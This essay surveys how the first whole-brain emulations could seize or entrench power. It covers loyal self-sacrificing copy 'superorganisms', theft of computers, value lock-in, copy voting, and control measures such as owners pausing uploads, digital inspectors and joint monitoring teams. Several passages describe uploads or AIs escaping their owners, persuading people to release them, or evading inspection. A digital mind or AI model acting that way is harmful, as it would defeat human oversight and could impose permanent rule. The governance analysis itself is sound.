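Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how the first uploaders might impose their choices on everyone else. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

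The group begins by saving an upload at its best, when it is rested, focused and loyal. For each short task, the group starts a new copy from the saved file and deletes it when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Deleting the copies so soon also gives them no time to change their minds. Before relying on the file, the group can test copies in staged situations, such as offering one a bribe, and watch what happens in its emulated brain. Later copies come from the same file, so they start with the loyalties that the tests revealed.

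The copies have to accept deletion, and Shulman gives several reasons why some people would. Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological connection is what matters might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if another copy will continue their projects. Even an upload that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to each other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to do the same.

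A superorganism could staff an entire army, police force and civil service with copies of one mind, and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. Shulman imagines one such copy for every other resident. He notes that this could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method works equally well for either, so the outcome depends on whose mind is copied.

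Deterrence might fail too. In Shulman's example, two powers can each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who care about their own lives have a strong reason not to attack. But a superorganism of 10,000 copies would have 1,000 left, and once it had rebuilt its hardware, four rounds of doubling would more than replace the dead. Bostrom and Shulman add that criminal law relies on people fearing punishment, so to deter such a group, judges might have to threaten its goals or punish whoever created it.

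Robin Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that families and firms often get their members to share values, but nations do so much less, and he sees no reason for uploads to be very different. Copies that do different jobs need to learn different things, and their values may change as they learn. A group that keeps restarting from one saved file avoids that change in values but loses most of what its members discover. The copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. Hanson thinks uploads could get most of the benefits of cooperation from contracts and property rights, as people do now.

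Hanson's objections are persuasive about how an economy would develop over a long time. They are less reassuring about a seizure of power, which requires loyalty from a fairly small number of people for a fairly short time. Those people, such as soldiers surrounding a parliament, don't need to be inventive. Hanson also accepts that strong loyalty works on a small scale, and the early uploaders would be a small group.

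### Stealing computers

Early uploaders with little hardware might take other people's. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time as they protect other property, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if processing time is easy to steal.

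Stealing hardware would remove the main limit on copying. An upload that breaks into a data center can run more copies of itself there, and those copies can look for ways into the next one. Any of the 50,000 person-years spent finding software flaws could yield enough stolen hardware to make up for the computing power it used.

Theft also makes conquest more attractive. Someone who bombs a city destroys much of what they might want from it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacks a population of digital minds can replace them and leave the hardware running, then take everything the population used to produce. If nobody can tell who attacked, the victim's allies won't know whom to retaliate against.

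Stolen minds would also be valuable. An uploaded surgeon's file would contain a whole career's training, and a thief could put copies to work within hours. A country whose wealth consisted mainly of its uploads' skills might lose most of it in a single theft.

If researchers published their methods, many groups could build emulations at about the same time and none would get far ahead, but publishing would also help thieves. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness makes emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favor openness. Since nobody can take back a published method, it would be sensible to find out how secure the computers are before publishing.

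### What would weaken the lead

The most immediate obstacle is hardware. If one upload needs 20,000 chips to run at human speed, 1,000 copies running at 100 times that speed would need two billion. That is fifty times the 40 million chips that *AI 2027* forecasts the world will have at the end of this year, and two billion chips would use about 40 percent of the electricity the world now generates. A group that controlled all 40 million chips could run 2,000 uploads at human speed, which would do 1,000 person-years of work in six months, less than a large university does in that time.

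Early emulations might also be slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that they will run at no more than about five times human speed. At that rate, a four-year lead would give the first uploaders 20 years of thinking, compared with 4,000 years at a thousand times human speed.

Both limits will weaken as chips improve, so the lead would be more dangerous if emulation came late. If computers improve for decades before neuroscientists understand the brain well enough to emulate it, there could be enough computing power to run a million copies of the first successful upload. Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to come sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Their conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to delay uploading until the world is ready.

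Competition from rival laboratories would shorten the first uploaders' lead. A six-month lead gives uploads two and a half years of extra thinking time if they run at five times human speed, and fifty years if they run at a hundred times. Competition therefore limits slow uploads much more than fast ones, and it gives every laboratory a reason to skip safety checks.

AI may also already be stronger than the early uploaders when they arrive. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expect emulations to come in the distant future or after AGI, if they come at all. By then AIs would presumably have the best jobs and most of the computer chips. An upload couldn't seize much without the help of AIs, and whoever controlled those AIs would have little need for an upload.

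A little-noticed limit on early uploaders' power is that they would run on machines somebody else owns. The owner could pause an upload, search its memory, or restore an earlier version if it stopped cooperating. Unless the uploads control the building and its electricity supply, the owner holds much of the power that writers attribute to them. This only partly reduces the risk, because the owner may be planning a takeover, and clever uploads might persuade people to release them.

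### Ruling, setting standards and making changes permanent

The most obvious way for the first uploaders to impose their choices is to seize control. Wiley reports that Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, raised the possibility that a lone bad actor could upload and become "a hegemonic god, of sorts". *3. Uploading* describes a race in which uploads keep improving themselves and the fastest ends up running everything, including the other uploads. According to the essay, a virtual palace probably wouldn't satisfy the winner, because dictators want to be secure and obeyed. They rarely retire, because by then they have too many enemies.

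Early uploaders could also impose choices without giving orders. Suppose they write the first rules for how digital minds sign contracts, prove who they are and store their memories. Banks and courts adopt these rules because there are no others. Twenty years later, a person who objects to one of them can avoid it only by giving up banking. Shulman describes similar pressure between countries. A country that lets self-sacrificing copies do its work might grow so fast that its neighbors abandon their own restrictions to keep up. If they don't, it might eventually become strong enough to disarm them.

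A change to the shared environment can bind everyone, even if the person who made it loses power. A landowner released a few rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859, and Australians are still trying to get rid of the rabbits' descendants. An early uploader could release software that copies itself, alter the climate, or send machines to claim the rest of the solar system. Bostrom and Shulman note that existing property arrangements don't provide a stable way to divide the resources of space. People on Earth might not learn that someone had taken the asteroids until it was too late to object.

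Value lock-in means that one group's values govern the future and nobody else can revise them. A dictatorship doesn't always lead to lock-in, because dictators die and their successors often reverse what they did. A superorganism could avoid both problems by forever restarting its rulers and guards from copies saved in their original state. Even people who mean well might do this. For example, they might permanently ban the creation of suffering minds, but define suffering in a way that later generations would find badly mistaken.

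Lock-in could also happen without a seizure of power, if a majority voted for it or a group of uploads edited themselves so that they never wanted to reconsider. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly those that might remove the will to reverse them. They suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind watch the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. The earlier version would know too little to judge some improvements, but it would be more likely than the edited version to notice that something had gone wrong.

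### The least cautious group decides

The first upload could happen too soon even if everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that could each take an action affecting all the others. Each group wants what is best for everyone and acts on its own judgment. The paper shows that some group will take the action more often than is best.

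Suppose that uploading a person now would be a mistake, and that each laboratory able to do it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If the laboratories make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of *n* laboratories goes ahead is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5 percent for one laboratory, 40 percent for ten and 92 percent for fifty. None of them has become any less careful as the number grows. But one mistake is enough, so the decision effectively belongs to whichever laboratory is the most optimistic.

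Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder for a painting is the one who valued it most, and may well have overvalued it. Similarly, if a laboratory is about to upload someone while fifty equally capable laboratories are holding back, it should consider whether they have noticed a problem that it missed.

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists remedies such as discussing the matter before anyone acts, deferring to what the other groups believe, and deciding together. If the ten laboratories in the example decided by majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million. But the laboratories would have read the same papers and perhaps hired each other's staff. If they all relied on the same false theory of consciousness,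 they would all vote to go ahead, with disastrous results.

Requiring everyone's agreement could also be a mistake. If every laboratory could veto the first upload, the most pessimistic one would decide for all of them, and dying people might lose a good chance of survival because one committee was nervous. Societies have benefited a lot from scientists and dissidents who didn't wait for agreement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor conformity.

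Those people mostly did things that others could correct or ignore. A laboratory working alone can make mistakes in emulating a mouse without doing much harm to anyone outside it. The case for collective decisions is much stronger when an action might release fast, self-copying minds or claim resources permanently, because those results could not be undone.

### Who would go first?

The first volunteers may be unusually reckless. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain and could easily fail, so most careful people would let somebody else go first. Suppose one in ten suitable candidates is reckless, and reckless candidates are ten times as likely to volunteer as the others. Reckless people would then make up 53 percent of the volunteers.

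Something similar could happen after the upload. An upload that wants to improve itself quickly can alter thousands of copies of its own brain and keep the one that works best. Many of the others would be damaged or insane. Uploads who find this horrifying won't do it, so those who don't mind will tend to get ahead.

Some volunteers would have better motives, such as fear of what AI might do if nobody acted. A project could also start with people who had died of natural causes after agreeing to have their brains preserved. They would have had much less to lose, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of their attitude to risk. But neither point removes the concern about a billionaire who pays for the project in order to go first.

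Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first upload to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves" and don't want to leave the choice to a popular election. Their ideal candidate is no older than 65, dislikes conflict, thinks well of humanity, and has a history of helping people. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime, or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including narcissistic and antisocial personality disorders.

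They also use a list of ten basic human values from social psychology. They want people who care strongly about everyone's welfare and the people close to them, and who care less about power and tradition. They also want people who value achievement, independence and stimulation, because such people tend to be satisfied with their lives.

Most of this is sensible, but stimulation is an odd thing to look for. Psychologists define it as excitement, novelty and challenge, which are what a reckless volunteer would want from uploading. A dislike of conflict also has a drawback, because someone has to refuse when the project's funders ask for something wrong.

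The tests would also measure how people behave with ordinary human powers. Someone who has been modest and generous for fifty years has never been able to outvote a country or read an opponent's mind. *3. Uploading* argues that even very moral people might become dictators who interfere in everything and sincerely believe they know best. Careful selection could exclude people who are already dangerous, but it can't show how a decent person would change after a thousand years in power.

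### Uploading researchers to make AI safe

The best argument for giving a few people such a lead is that they could use it to make AI safe. Feygin and colleagues say the first upload should be an expert on AI, but they would prefer to upload a team of safety researchers at once, so that the team could restrain any member who behaved badly.

In their more detailed version of the plan, Salamon and Shulman argue that society could prepare rules for uploads before they existed, because human values and weaknesses are fairly well known. This would be harder for an unfamiliar kind of AI. Uploads would also speed up whenever computers did, so AI systems would seem to them to run at much the same speed, even though they will seem to biological researchers to get faster every year. The laboratory could save uploaded researchers in a state it had tested, give them narrow roles, and restart them if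 they began to drift, although Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule this out.

She doesn't think uploading would settle anything for long. If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded ones can do it faster, so uploading soon leads to AGI unless somebody stops the research.

If the plan worked, the team would choose the values of the first superintelligence, or at least the method for choosing them. A safe design is of limited use if a careless laboratory elsewhere builds a dangerous one, so the team would probably also need a way to stop everyone else's projects. That would mean watching the world's computers and being able to shut some down. Most people would be alarmed if even a government they had elected had those powers.

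An uploaded team that only gave advice would still effectively control decisions if the officials outside always followed its recommendations. Nobody outside could check those recommendations, because the team would have thought about AI for centuries.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* grants that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from humanity, but says the danger from AGI makes the risk worth taking. Whether this is right depends on how bad the alternative is. If unaided humans had a 50 percent chance of being killed by AI, and a team of uploaded researchers could reduce this to 10 percent, many people might accept a 20 percent risk that the team would end up ruling them. If the team could only reduce the chance from 10 percent to 5, they would be foolish to accept that same 20 percent risk. People who want to be uploaded researchers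 should not supply these estimates.

### Numbers, speed limits and inspection

Uploading many different people at once would prevent a single mind from getting far ahead. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently than they state their other conclusions, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Laboratories might then have stored many people's scans by the time someone learned how to run them.

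Cost makes it difficult to scan many people. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that making *N* copies from one scan would probably take far fewer resources than scanning *N* people. By the LessWrong memo's figures, scanning a hundred people in a year would take 1.6 million microscopes, with parts costing $100 billion to $200 billion. A laboratory in a hurry would therefore scan one person and make 99 copies.

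Even a hundred different uploads would stay balanced only if someone controlled copying. If one doubled its numbers seven times while the rest made no copies, it would have 128 copies and outnumber the other 99. A hundred employees of one company would also be a much weaker safeguard than the volunteers from many countries and cultures that Feygin and colleagues want.

A law that held uploads to human speed would not by itself limit the total work they could do. The 1,000 copies would do 500 person-years of work in six months instead of 50,000, but the laboratory could use the same chips to run 100,000 copies at human speed and get 50,000 again. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the total computing power that one group could use for uploads.

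A speed limit would still be useful, because some advantages come only from speed. A hundred thousand people working at normal human speed can't have a fifty-year career in six months or react to a crisis before anyone else has noticed it. A limit would also give outsiders time to check what uploads were doing. Uploads running at a hundred times human speed would experience more than eight years between monthly inspections.

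Outside inspectors could find the first uploads by their power use, since an early upload's 14 megawatts would be hard to hide from an electricity company. Later uploads would use far less, so inspectors would have to look inside the computers. People would reasonably worry about privacy, since some of those computers would contain their thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and forgets everything else it saw. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked.

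Countries that distrust each other could build joint teams of uploads. In Shulman's version, each government contributes copies, and any member can raise the alarm without the others' agreement. The team's messages to the outside are short and public, so nobody can hide a code in them. The team regularly returns to a saved state, which keeps it from carrying one country's secrets to another.

These designs depend on emulations or AGI that people can trust. They would do little to restrain the first upload, because the inspectors wouldn't exist yet. They could also make tyranny easier, because an authority able to search every computer, and every mind on it, would have the power a tyrant needs. Joint control reduces that danger as long as the members really distrust each other.

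Any of these limits would also have to cover more than one country. If only careful countries restricted speed and copying, the early uploaders who shaped the future would come from countries without those limits.

### One upload, 10,001 votes

Suppose all 10,000 people in a town oppose giving its water to a data center, and one upload is in favor. If every copy gets a vote, the upload can win by copying itself until there are 10,001 of it, which takes at most 14 rounds of doubling.

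Running all the copies at once would take 200 million of today's chips. But if the town accepts postal ballots, the upload could run them one at a time on its own hardware, giving each copy a minute to fill in a ballot before deleting it and starting the next. At normal speed, this would take about a week. Election law would therefore have to specify whether copies can vote and how long a copy must exist to qualify.

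*3. Uploading* proposes that votes belong to the biological person each upload came from. All 10,001 copies would share one vote, and the town would win by 10,000 to one. The same rule would apply if the original was still alive. The rule is easy to understand and removes any electoral reason to make copies.

Splitting one vote among a person's copies becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. After forty years, one might be a nurse with children and another a soldier on the other side of the world, yet each would have one ten-thousandth of a vote because their original made so many copies. A town could instead give each copy its own vote after eighteen calendar years, as it does with children. That would stop anyone from winning next month's election by copying themselves, but an upload could still make copies now to win an election eighteen years later.

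Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin. This would be hard on the copies, who didn't commit the crime, but giving them full votes would let the crime succeed.

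A company could also get the same result despite voting rules. It could scan 10,001 different employees and edit them all to agree, and each would have a vote under the one-original rule. Or the copies could campaign instead of voting. With 10,001 of them, every resident could have a personal canvasser who never got tired, and the residents might vote for the data center themselves. Bostrom and Shulman note that campaign finance laws, among others, may need revision because they assume that groups find it hard to coordinate.

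Whatever rule a society prefers, it would have to adopt it before there were many copies. Afterward, the copies could vote on it.

### The same power without uploads

AI companies may get most of these advantages without scanning anyone. At the workshop Wiley describes, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether the world would be safer if a few wise people oversaw its AIs or if the public controlled them. He said that a few people already oversee AI, but that they are "the corporate and military leaders who happen to grab the reins," and nobody chose them for their wisdom. Goertzel preferred democratic control, while Wiley worried that a majority might use AI against minorities.

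If, as in the earlier cost comparison, an AI needed a two-hundredth as many chips as an upload, a company with hardware for 1,000 uploads could run 200,000 AIs instead. Bostrom and Shulman expect that developers will eventually be able to engineer and inspect AIs' motives. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce would have much of what makes a superorganism dangerous, including soldiers and officials who never refuse an order.

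An AI company could lose control of its AIs, leaving no human in charge. An upload, by contrast, starts with one person's values and has good reason to trust its own copies. A takeover by an upload is therefore less likely to end in human extinction, but perhaps more likely to end in a stable dictatorship.

The head of an AI company will die one day, and until then has to deal with courts, shareholders and employees who may resign. Uploading would remove the limit set by death, and a workforce of loyal copies would make resignations less of a constraint. The people best able to pay for early uploading will probably be those who already own the chips, so its main effect might be to make the existing group of rulers permanent rather than to create a new one.

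Rules against concentrated power should be in place before the first upload. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to share control over any autonomous security or military force, so that nobody can use one in a coup. Such a rule could cover both AI soldiers, which will probably come first, and uploaded ones.
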